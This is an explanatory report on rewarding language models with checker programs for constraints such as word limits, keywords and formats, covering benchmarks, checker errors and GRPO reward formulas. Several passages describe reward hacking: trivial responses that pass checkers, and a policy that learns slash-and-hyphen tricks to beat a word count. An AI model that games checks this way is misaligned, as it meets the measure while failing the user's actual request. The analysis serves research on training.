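# Rewarding Language Models for Meeting Checkable Constraints: Length Limits, Formats, Keywords and Their Effects

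## What checkable constraints are and how a model can be rewarded for meeting them

People who write prompts for language models often add requirements on the form of the answer, such as a length limit, a file format or a word that must appear. A short program can test many of these, and since late 2024 developers have used such programs to score a model's responses during training. Take the prompt "Write an announcement for our chess club's summer event. Use at most 100 words, and use the word 'tournament' exactly three times." The first sentence is the request, meaning the task without any constraints on the form of the answer. The second adds two checkable constraints, which are requirements that a program can test without judging meaning. For the word limit, the program splits the response at its spaces and counts the pieces. For the keyword, it counts matches. Neither test checks whether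 the announcement gives the right date or would bring anybody to the club, so a response containing only the word "tournament" three times passes both.

If the club had also asked for the announcement to be funny, it would have added a judged requirement, which a reader or another language model has to assess. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, use almost this case, "write with a funny tone", as an example of an instruction with no clear standard of compliance. Many papers call checkable constraints "hard" or "verifiable" and judged requirements "soft". Benchmarks also differ in which kind they test. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for instance, uses two benchmarks scored by a program alongside FollowBench. The paper has a language model grade FollowBench's requirements on content,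 situation, style, format and example, because code cannot verify them.

A checker is a program that tests whether a response meets one constraint and returns pass or fail. Developers usually write one checker per template, such as "answer with at most {N} words", and fill in the number afterwards, so a few dozen functions can cover thousands of prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few instructions are verifiable in every case, because a simple test will always give the wrong result on some responses. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, add that they used only constraints for which they could easily write a function, and that some of these may look contrived. The constraints in this literature are therefore a selection from what users ask for, chosen in large part because they are easy to program.

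### Learning from scores

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each a number called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes responses with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. This repeats with new prompts. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent run on checkable constraints that used 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt for 1,400 steps.

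That run used a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for all responses to the same prompt. Suppose three of eight chess announcements meet both constraints and earn a reward of 1, while the other five earn 0. The average is 0.375, so each passing response has an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.375. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update favors or discourages the response, and its size determines how strongly. The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

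In the older and still common arrangement, the reward comes from a reward model, itself a neural network. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or a language model pick the better one, and train the network so that the score r of the chosen response y₁ exceeds that of the rejected response y₂. In symbols, training maximizes

log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the judges would prefer y₁. A reward model can score any response to any prompt, including how funny an announcement is. But it also learns whatever habits its judges had. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models, mention a well-known one: human and machine judges alike tend to favor longer responses.

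A checker has no such tendencies because it isn't trained on preferences. It takes very little computation to run, whereas a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade) uses memory and computing time at every training step. It also gives the same result for the same response every time. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reasons for the popularity of checkers in testing, where the alternatives are expensive, subjective and sensitive to the choice of judge. Lambert and colleagues gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to training in which a program replaces the reward model. When the program checks constraints of the kind described here rather than, say, the answer to a mathematics problem, the training is usually called IF-RLVR, where "IF" stands for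 instruction following.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* credits its deterministic checkers with avoiding reward hacking on long chains of reasoning. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward is meant to measure. The claim is plausible for hacks that exploit the quirks of a learned scorer, but it cannot hold for reward hacking in general, because the three-word chess announcement hacks a checker and works every time.

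Partly to keep a policy from wandering into such territory, many training runs subtract a penalty from the reward. Lambert and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

in which v is the program's reward for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. A low β lets the policy chase the reward at the expense of resemblance to its old self. In their experiments, policies that drifted further usually had lower average scores across the whole set of benchmarks, though there was an exception. Practice varies a good deal. Lambert and colleagues tried coefficients mostly between 0.01 and 0.1, Yoon and colleagues used 0.001, and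 the Instella-MoE run dropped the penalty altogether so that the policy could move more freely.

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example responses to example prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often follows SFT. It trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without using a separate reward model or needing to sample new text during training. In most before-and-after comparisons of IF-RLVR, the baseline model has been through SFT, DPO or both.

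### IFEval and IFBench

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, published IFEval in November 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 constraint templates in nine groups, including keywords, length, letter case, punctuation and format. The templates include a minimum or maximum number of words, a ban on commas, an exact closing phrase, and output entirely in JSON, a standard data format. The team attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. A randomly chosen constraint can still be too loose to affect the answer. In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, giving the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words, but the sample answer is only one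 line long.

IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2025, was designed to be harder. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint templates in seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and a custom group of hand-written tasks. For example, one template requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. Each prompt has at most two constraints. The requests come mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and annotators checked that each request was compatible with its constraints. In a multi-turn version, the model is given a request and an answer, and must rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues also released IFTrain, a separate set of 29 constraints with checkers, for training only.

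Both benchmarks score responses in two ways, strict and loose. Strict scoring runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that this rejects some responses that a person would accept. In their example, the model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the phrase in bold, so the text match fails because of the added asterisks. Loose scoring for IFEval therefore checks eight versions of the response, one for each combination of three optional edits, which are removing the bold and italic markers, the first line, and the last line. If any version passes, the constraint counts as met. Loose scoring also accepts correct JSON that follows a line such as "Sure, here is the answer:", which is the example *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses to explain how the two methods differ.

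Loose scoring can pass responses that break a constraint, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A response of 105 words fails a 100-word limit under strict scoring, but if its first line has ten words, it passes under loose scoring because removing that line leaves 95 words. Because loose scoring checks each constraint separately, two constraints in one prompt can also pass on two different edited versions, even when no single version meets both.

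Accuracy can be measured per constraint or per prompt. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that a model meets. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it meets every constraint, and it is usually lower. For example, if a model has a 90 percent chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it will meet all the constraints in a three-constraint prompt only about 73 percent of the time.

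Suppose a test consists of the chess prompt and the cake email. The model's announcement stays under 100 words but uses "tournament" only twice, and its email ends with the right phrase in bold. The table gives the resulting scores for all four combinations, next to those that Zhou and colleagues reported for two models from 2023.

| Measure | Chess and cake example | GPT-4 (%) | PaLM 2 S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
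| Prompt-level strict | 0 of 2 | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Instruction-level strict | 1 of 3 | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Prompt-level loose | 1 of 2 | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Instruction-level loose | 2 of 3 | 85.37 | 59.11 |

GPT-4's scores on the strictest and most lenient measures differ by more than eight points, and those of the weaker PaLM 2 S differ by sixteen. This matters when comparing papers, because they do not all report the same measure. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval, while Lambert and colleagues use prompt-level loose accuracy in their evaluation suite. Yoon and colleagues also use the prompt-level loose score, on IFBench, and call it constraint satisfaction. They compare it with response quality, for which LLM judges rate how well the response answers the request from 1 to 10.

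### From benchmark to reward

Zhou and colleagues built their checkers to grade finished models. A year later, in November 2024, Lambert and colleagues used checkers for the same family of constraints as a reward. This appears to be the first published use of this kind, although earlier work had already trained models on automatic checks of mathematical answers. About half of their 29,946 training prompts carried constraints from IFEval's list, and the rest were mathematics problems. Interconnects' *Tülu 3*, the blog post that announced the models, described the method as limited for the time being to "math and precise instructions". *STAIF* (2026) describes the gains for instruction following as modest, but the method spread. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on constraints alone, and by the end of that year large training recipes included them. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 30,186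 constraint prompts for the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model and 38,000 for that of its instruct model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) has a separate reinforcement learning stage for instruction following, with constraints from both IFEval and IFTrain. In the Instella-MoE run of 2026, constraint prompts were the only training data in the reinforcement stage.

The rest of the report is about two questions that this history leaves open. The first is whether the skill carries over to other constraints. Once developers train on IFEval's templates, a high IFEval score may show only that the model has practiced those 25 tasks. Lambert and colleagues already worried about this and wrote a separate test with 52 constraints from outside IFEval's list. IFBench serves the same purpose with held-out constraints, which are types of constraint that the model did not see in training. Pyatkin and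 colleagues found that leading models of 2025 did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval. The question matters in practice because users can invent endless new constraints and because, according to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation site Artificial Analysis judges instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

A response can pass a checker and still be a poor answer. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a substantive explanation, which the judges scored 9.33 out of 10. When the request came with the added constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the checker but scored 2.00 with the judges. The example does not establish that training on checkers caused this behavior, but a reward from checkers alone would reinforce such responses.

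Some loss of quality, however, comes from the constraint rather than the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Any recipe that obeys will be worse than an ordinary one, whereas it is easy to write a good explanation that contains exactly five numbers. A fair measurement has to separate the loss that the constraint makes unavoidable from the loss that the policy could have avoided.

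## Choosing the constraints and writing the checkers

Before training, developers collect constraint templates, fill in the variables, attach the resulting constraints to requests, remove impossible combinations, and write and test a checker for each template. Because the reward depends on these steps, a mistake in any of them affects what the policy learns.

### From templates to prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues asked people outside their team for constraints they had tried on chatbots, and wrote others themselves to cover skills such as counting and copying. IFTrain's templates are building blocks. Several, for instance, are versions of a copying task in which the model repeats a span of the prompt, with or without an edit.

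A template such as "at most {N} words" then needs a number, which determines how hard the constraint is. A limit as loose as the 487 words in the ice-rink prompt gives every response the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from it. A model's compliance can also vary erratically from one number to the next. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 48 IFEval prompts with word-count constraints and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. With the small model Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail, although the second limit is slightly easier. For training, Pyatkin and colleagues drew values from wider ranges than IFEval uses.

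The checker takes the constraints from a record, not from the wording of the prompt. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version of IFEval for 14 Indian languages, uses the same record format as the original: an identifying number, the prompt, a list of constraint identifiers and a list of values. The record for the chess prompt would hold one identifier for the word limit, with the value 100, and another for keyword frequency, with the values "tournament" and 3. If somebody rewrites the prompt to allow 120 words but doesn't update the values in the record, the checker will still apply the limit of 100, which the model was not given.

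Dong, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this when they had a language model rewrite IFEval's prompts. They gave GPT-5-mini each new test case with the code of the checking functions and asked whether the case was valid. It caught 898 of 900 cases with planted errors. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because they had refined its instructions on the same 900 cases and accepted that it would also flag some valid ones.

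Pyatkin and colleagues sampled requests at random from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and attached up to six constraints to each. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) keeps IFEval's proportions, with one constraint in 56.4 percent of prompts, two in 33.1 percent and three in 10.5 percent.

Attaching constraints at random produces contradictions, such as a response that must be all capitals and all lowercase. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore keep a dictionary of conflicting constraints and consult it when they combine constraints. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* also excludes some less obvious pairs. Quotation marks around the whole response conflict with a fixed closing phrase, because the response would have to end with both. IFEval's letter-case rules require English text, so they conflict with a requirement to respond in another language.

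Such a dictionary works on templates, but some conflicts depend on the values filled into them. A 50-word limit allows two mentions of "budget" but not sixty. The developer must either ban the pair and lose good prompts, or allow it and check the values too. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) adds an experimental approach. It analyzes all 231 pairs of 22 constraints and separates the impossible combinations from those that are possible but that models fail to meet.

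A constraint can also clash with the request. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news article in two words. The researchers had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how well each request, constraint and response fit together, and dropped everything below 8. IFBench's annotators screened for such cases, but the 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts of Pyatkin and colleagues were checked against the conflict dictionary, which covers clashes between constraints but not with the request. The training data may therefore include quite a few prompts like the tiramisu recipe without repeated words, where a policy can earn the reward only by spoiling the answer.

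Working backwards from an existing response can avoid most conflicts between constraints. For *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built the training set VerInstruct from 25,000 existing pairs of instruction and response. Llama 3.1 70B listed constraints that each response already met, such as its style, and scripts derived length constraints from the response's actual length. The team then added these constraints to the instruction. The existing response shows that the constraints can all be met together, unless Llama described it wrongly. The final set has 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each, far more than could safely be combined at random.

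### A checker at work

Suppose a manager writes: "Tell the staff why there is no summer party. Use at most 50 words and mention 'budget' twice." A simple program for the two constraints could look like this:

```
function check(response):
    words = split(response, at spaces and line breaks)
    words = [lowercase(strip_outer_punctuation(w)) for w in words]
    short_enough = (number of words <= 50)
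    mentions = number of words equal to "budget"
    return short_enough and (mentions == 2)
```

The table shows what it returns for three responses.

| Response | Words | Mentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be no summer party because the events budget ran out in May. The new budget starts in January, so we hope to hold a winter party instead. | 29 | 2 | pass |
| There will be no summer party because we have no money left for events this year. | 16 | 0 | fail |
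| There will be no summer party. We have spent this year's budget, and next year's budgets will be smaller. | 19 | 1 | fail |

The third result is debatable. Most managers would probably accept "budgets" as a mention, but the program looks for an exact match. Searching for "budget" anywhere inside a word would let this response pass, but it would also count "budgetary" and "budgeting" as mentions. Hyphens cause a similar problem. The program treats "budget-friendly" as one word and not as a mention, while splitting at hyphens would make it two words and a mention. Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings and lists, affects the length. The program counts a dash followed by a space as a word, so a 45-word list with eight dashed items comes to 53 words and fails. "Twice" is also ambiguous, since the program rejects a third mention that the manager might not mind.

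Code can't determine what the manager meant. It is often easier to reword the template so that the prompt states what the code tests, for example "use the exact word 'budget', not 'budgets', exactly two times". The policy then has a fair chance of inferring the rule. The drawback is that the training prompts sound less and less like those that people write.

### What a wrong verdict teaches

A checker makes an error when its result differs from what a careful reader of the constraint would decide. In a false failure, the checker rejects a response that meets the constraint, and in a false pass, it accepts one that doesn't. The announcement that consists only of "tournament" three times is a correct pass, even though it is useless to the club.

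A single checker error can matter a lot in GRPO. If eight responses to the party prompt would all satisfy the manager, but one uses "budgets" for its second mention, seven earn 1 and one earns 0, for an average of 0.875. The seven each get an advantage of +0.125, while the response with the plural gets −0.875. The update strongly discourages a harmless word choice, and over many prompts the policy would learn to avoid plurals of keywords, dashes in lists, or anything else the checker misreads. This makes the writing a little stiffer, but the policy still learns to meet the constraint.

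Now suppose the request is much harder to answer in 50 words. All eight responses are too long, but one joins so many words with slashes and hyphens that the program counts only 48. It passes and gets an advantage of +0.875, while the other seven fail and get −0.125. The update strongly reinforces this trick, and the next group of responses will probably contain more of it. False passes are therefore the more dangerous error in training, especially on difficult constraints, where few responses pass without the trick. A checker that rejects every response does less harm than either error, since eight equal rewards produce no update.

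In the few published audits, most checker errors are false failures. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of checkable constraints in Brazilian Portuguese, includes a manual review of 100 verdicts. Human judgment agreed with the program on 92 of them, including all 53 passes. The other eight were false failures, so 17 percent of the program's 47 failure verdicts were wrong, compared with 8 percent of verdicts overall. The errors came from three functions, including one that looked for connectives in a word list that lacked some valid forms and another that expected bullet points in a form the prompt hadn't specified. *CAPITU* concludes that its accuracy scores are lower bounds on the models' real performance.

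*Instruction Stacking Collapse* compares 19 checkers with labels assigned by a person who had not seen the checkers' verdicts, using 15 to 31 responses for most checkers. The comparison revealed a bug in one checker, which mistook the opening line of a code block for a short title. After the bug was fixed, 18 checkers agreed with the labels in every case. The checker for "at least two named sources" wrongly failed three of 15 responses. This constraint comes closest to requiring an understanding of the text, because a sentence can name a source in many different ways.

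*Checking the Checkers* (2026) found the same pattern for programs that grade mathematics answers in RLVR. When they accept an answer, it is correct at least 99 percent of the time, but on average they recognize only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct, mostly rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. False passes can still be built into the code, as in one grading program that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

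These results are more reassuring for benchmarks than for training. Even for a benchmark, zero errors in 53 passes is compatible with a true error rate of about five percent. The bigger problem for training is that the two audits of constraint checkers looked at responses written for a test. A policy in training produces many thousands of responses and shifts toward whatever passes, so a loophole that an audit of a hundred verdicts would probably miss can become the usual way of answering. An audit for training would have to sample passes again late in the run, after the policy has had time to shift toward any loopholes.

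### Code or a language model as the judge

An LLM judge would handle "budgets" correctly, and it can assess judged requirements too. Peng and colleagues compared the two options in a pilot test before they trained anything. They used a benchmark that gives two responses to each instruction, and the task is to pick the one that follows the instruction better. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper on reward models by Peng and others. It is also called IFBench, but it is unrelated to the 58 constraint templates of Pyatkin and colleagues. It covers length, format and keywords as checkable constraints, and style and content as judged requirements. In some pairs the worse response breaks only checkable constraints, and in others it breaks only judged requirements.

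| Method | Only checkable constraints broken (% correct) | Only judged requirements broken (% correct) | Overall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code plus QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its verdict, and Qwen2.5-72B is an ordinary language model. Most of these scores look far too low, since guessing would be right half the time. This is probably because ties count as errors, so a method is marked wrong if it passes both responses or fails both. Code that checks only length, format and keywords will usually return the same result for two responses that differ in tone. The judges scored low on checkable constraints for a different reason. They did worst on keywords and length, and Peng and colleagues suspect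 that this is because language models are poor at counting.

A language model wrote the code for each constraint in this test, so the 60.6 percent reflects the model's programming ability as well as the value of running code. The table supports using code to check constraints that require counting and a language model to check those that require reading for meaning. Peng and colleagues adopted this split for their training runs with a mixed reward.

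Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, studied the same question by examining the reward. They took 100 VerInstruct prompts with 16 responses each and scored every group ten times with language models alone and ten times with code checkers added. The top-ranked response met all checkable constraints in 48.0 percent of scorings without the checkers and 69.5 percent with them. This gain is partly circular, since the same checkers contributed to the ranking and defined success. The checkers also made the training signal steadier, a result that doesn't have this problem. The sign of a response's advantage flipped between repeated scorings 18.6 percent of the time without checkers and 11.8 percent with them.

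### Checkers that language models write

People can write checking functions by hand for a few dozen templates, but not for thousands of different constraints. Dong, Lu and colleagues automated this work with AutoIF in June 2024, five months before Tülu 3. However, they used the checkers to sort responses into examples for SFT and pairs for DPO, rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning.

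AutoIF starts from a small set of handwritten constraints, which a language model rewrites into many variants. For each variant, the model writes several checking functions and test cases, and a Python interpreter runs every function on every case. The pipeline keeps the functions that get more than half of the cases right and the cases that more than half of the functions get right. The model then translates each remaining function back into an instruction without relying on the original wording. A separate classifier compares this instruction with the original, and the pipeline drops the constraint if they contradict each other. For the party prompt, this comparison would catch a function that tested for at least 50 words instead of at most 50.

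The test would probably not catch the problem with "budgets". The same model writes the functions and the test cases, so if it always treats a mention as an exact match, they will agree and the checker will get a perfect score. The test measures consistency, and a threshold of one half is lenient even for that.

Other pipelines narrow the task to leave less room for error. Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write code only for length, format and keyword constraints, checked the short scripts by hand and found almost no errors. In Weng and colleagues' pipeline, a language model first extracts constraints from the prompt into a fixed list of types, such as word counts or required opening words, and then turns only these entries into code. This is partly for security, because a prompt could otherwise get harmful instructions into a program that runs on the training machines. Each checker has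 to run once on a sample input, and if it fails, the pipeline regenerates it up to three times. This test catches code that crashes but not code that counts the wrong thing. If a checker crashes repeatedly during training, the response gets a fail even if it meets the constraint.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, combine code with an LLM judge. A language model translates the instruction into a logical formula whose parts are individual constraints. It writes a Python program for each part that logic can settle and a short question for the judge for each part that depends on meaning. A solver then combines the results to determine whether the formula holds. The formula can express conditional instructions like "if you include a table, leave out the bullet points", which a plain list of passes and fails can't. Su and colleagues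 report that the system clearly beats LLM judges working alone. But if the generated code still fails after three repairs, the judge takes over that constraint, so some word counts may come from a language model and suffer from the weakness at counting that Peng and colleagues observed.

Human review remains the most thorough safeguard. For *CCTU*, a benchmark for models that use software tools, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also had a language model write the checking code. Graduate students then inspected and corrected it until two in a row found nothing wrong. This was practical for 200 test cases but would not be for a training set with tens of thousands of prompts and a new checker for each, which is one reason to prefer a small number of templates with well-tested functions.

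### How much of what users want is checkable

In VerInstruct, a judge checks about 77.7 percent of the constraints and code checks the other 22.3 percent, or roughly 1.4 of the 6.2 constraints in an average prompt. Weng and colleagues ran their own extraction on about 5,000 prompts from the same set and found 8,887 constraints that code could check, or 1.78 per prompt. The counts differ because the two teams used different criteria for what code can check, but by either count most constraints need a judge.

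The extracted constraints are also fairly uniform. About 68 percent require or forbid particular text, anywhere in the response or in a specific place, and the remaining 32 percent involve counts.

| Type of constraint | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains given text | 2,797 | 31.5 |
| Number of paragraphs | 1,954 | 22.0 |
| Begins with given text | 1,604 | 18.0 |
| Avoids given text | 718 | 8.1 |
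| Number of words | 657 | 7.4 |
| All others | 1,157 | 13.0 |

Llama and a set of scripts wrote VerInstruct's constraints, though, so these shares describe a training set and not what people ask for. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) collects 7,523 requests that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. GPT-4o split the requests into 24,731 constraints, about three per request. One user wanted a summary of computer science in 100 words for a high school student, which combines a checkable constraint (the length) with a judged requirement (the audience).

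The most common types were instructions to include or avoid something and instructions to emphasize something. These categories don't separate constraints that code can test from those it can't. "Include the word 'budget'" and "include the main objections to the plan" both belong to the first type, but a string search can check only the former. We therefore can't calculate the exact share of checkable constraints from the data, but the data do show that users ask about content more than form. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) also drew on real requests, found an average of 3.5 constraints in each, and dismisses rule-based evaluation for them as infeasible.

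Each sample is skewed in its own way. Lior and colleagues removed coding tasks, where strict output formats are probably common, and kept only the tenth of the remaining requests that a language model most confidently classified as containing constraints. So their data can't show how often users set constraints.

Checkable constraints can still be important even though they are a minority. In the tests by Lior and colleagues, models had the most trouble with length, followed by format, and did comparatively well on emphasis. If that holds, checkers cover some of the requirements on which models most need training. But an LLM judge graded the responses, including for length, so some of the recorded failures may be the judge's miscounts.

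## Combining the checks into a reward and training on it

A checker returns pass or fail for one constraint, but many training prompts carry several constraints, and GRPO needs a single number for each response. Developers therefore have to decide how much reward to give a response that meets only some of the constraints. Suppose the manager adds a third constraint to the prompt: "Tell the staff why there is no summer party. Use at most 50 words, mention 'budget' twice and use no commas." A response whose only fault is one comma is close to what the manager asked for, but it may be as useless as a response that ignores all three constraints if the text has to go into a comma-separated file.

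### Four reward formulas

The Tülu 3 team used the simplest formula, a fixed bonus:

v(x, y) = 10 if the program accepts response y to prompt x, and 0 if it doesn't.

The team chose a bonus of 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. The size matters because training subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. At the same β, a bonus of 10 offsets the penalty for ten times as much drift from the original model as a bonus of 1. The policy lost 10 points for a response that hit the length limit before it was finished. The mathematics half of the training prompts consisted of 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 7,500 competition problems from MATH.

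Tülu 3's training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. In PPO, a second network predicts the reward, and the advantage depends on how far the actual reward is above or below the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a prediction, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

For prompts with several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues add up the results:

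R = Σ passᵢ · multiplierᵢ · weightᵢ,

where passᵢ is the checker's result for constraint i. The other two factors let a developer value some constraints more than others. If they all equal 1, the reward is the number of constraints met.

*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fraction of a prompt's constraints that a response meets as the reward. When GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, this fraction produces the same advantages as the number of constraints met. Without that division, using the number met produces larger updates for prompts with many constraints.

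The all-or-nothing reward multiplies the results of the checks, so a single failure makes it zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, uses this reward on 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each. The best argument for it comes from Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, who note that a response with one violation is often unusable, although they train on the fraction of constraints met.

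### One training step

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the party prompt. Response A meets all three constraints, B contains a comma, C is too long, and D breaks every constraint. GRPO computes the advantage of each response as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Under the fraction reward, the four responses earn 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0. The average is 0.583 and the standard deviation is 0.363, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.583) / 0.363, or about 1.15. The table gives the advantages under three formulas, including a weighted sum in which the word limit counts double.

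| Response | Constraints met | Fraction | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | +1.15 | +1.18 | +1.73 |
| B | Word limit, keyword | +0.23 | +0.51 | −0.58 |
| C | Keyword, no commas | +0.23 | −0.17 | −0.58 |
| D | None | −1.61 | −1.52 | −0.58 |

The formulas agree on A and D but not on B and C. The fraction reward makes B and C more likely, even though each breaks a constraint, because they score above the group's average. The all-or-nothing reward gives them the same negative advantage as D, which meets none of the constraints. Doubling the weight of the word limit is enough to make C less likely. The fraction reward stops encouraging responses like B and C once most responses in a group meet all three constraints, because a response that meets two then falls below the average and gets a negative advantage.

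The update then changes the probability of every token in each response. For a given token, let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. GRPO maximizes the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

minus a KL penalty if the run has one. The clip function holds ρ within a narrow band, and Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Raising a token's probability by more than 20 percent in one update therefore earns nothing extra, which keeps a single lucky group from changing the policy too much.

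All tokens in a response share the same advantage. Under the fraction reward, the stray comma in B gets +0.23, like the words around it, because the algorithm has no information about which token caused the failure. The policy can learn to avoid commas only over many groups, in which responses with commas score lower on average than those without.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. If three responses meet all three constraints and the fourth meets two, the advantages are +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the fourth. The advantages are the same if the fourth meets none, so training pushes the policy away from a near miss as strongly as from a complete failure. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues call this low-variance amplification. The advantages are also the same if three responses meet only one constraint and the fourth meets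 none, although the policy is then doing badly on the prompt. They call this mean-centering blindness, because subtracting the average removes how good the group was.

### Fraction or all-or-nothing

In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with both rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint prompts and, separately, on MulDimIF, a data set with four levels of difficulty. They also trained Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems with added constraints and tested it on 420 problems from the MathIF benchmark. The last column of the table shows their own method, POLPO.

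| Test (% of prompts) | Before training | All-or-nothing | Fraction | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts, all constraints met | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| Same test, only prompts with five constraints | 3.7 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 26.2 |
| MulDimIF, all constraints met | 57.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MathIF without reasoning, all constraints met | 31.2 | 55.7 | 76.0 | 81.4 |
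| MathIF without reasoning, all constraints met and answer correct | 5.7 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| MathIF with reasoning, all constraints met and answer correct | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 33.8 |

For the larger model, the choice between the two rewards hardly matters, since the overall differences of 0.7 and 0.8 points are within the variation between training runs. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with three models on seven benchmarks, using a reward that also covered judged requirements. The fraction reward scored higher in 17 of 21 cases, usually by less than two points.

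The all-or-nothing reward does surprisingly well on prompts with five constraints, given that the untrained model met all five only 3.7 percent of the time. This is probably because the training set also contained prompts with one or two constraints, where complete success is common, so the policy could learn each skill there and then combine them. The small model's results only partly fit this explanation. With reasoning turned on, the fraction reward scored eight points higher than the all-or-nothing reward on problems where both the answer and the form had to be right. Without reasoning, the fraction reward raised constraint satisfaction by twenty points more, but the policy solved fewer of the problems (27.1 percent against 31.4), and the combined score was about the same.

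The fraction reward also has a weakness, which Yamashita and colleagues show with a toy programming task. A small policy had to assemble a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Sixty inputs served as the checks, and when the two numbers were 3 and 11, only the input 33 tested the overlap. After about 154,000 sampled programs, the policy trained on the fraction reward passed 98 percent of the checks on average, but its chance of passing the check for 33 was 0.03 percent. A policy could similarly collect most of the reward on a six-constraint prompt without ever learning the hardest constraint.

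POLPO doesn't turn the checks into a reward at all. It ranks one response above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more. A therefore ranks above B and C, and both rank above D. B and C stay unranked against each other, since each meets a constraint that the other breaks. Each response y also has a score based on the policy's own probabilities, as in DPO:

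s(y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

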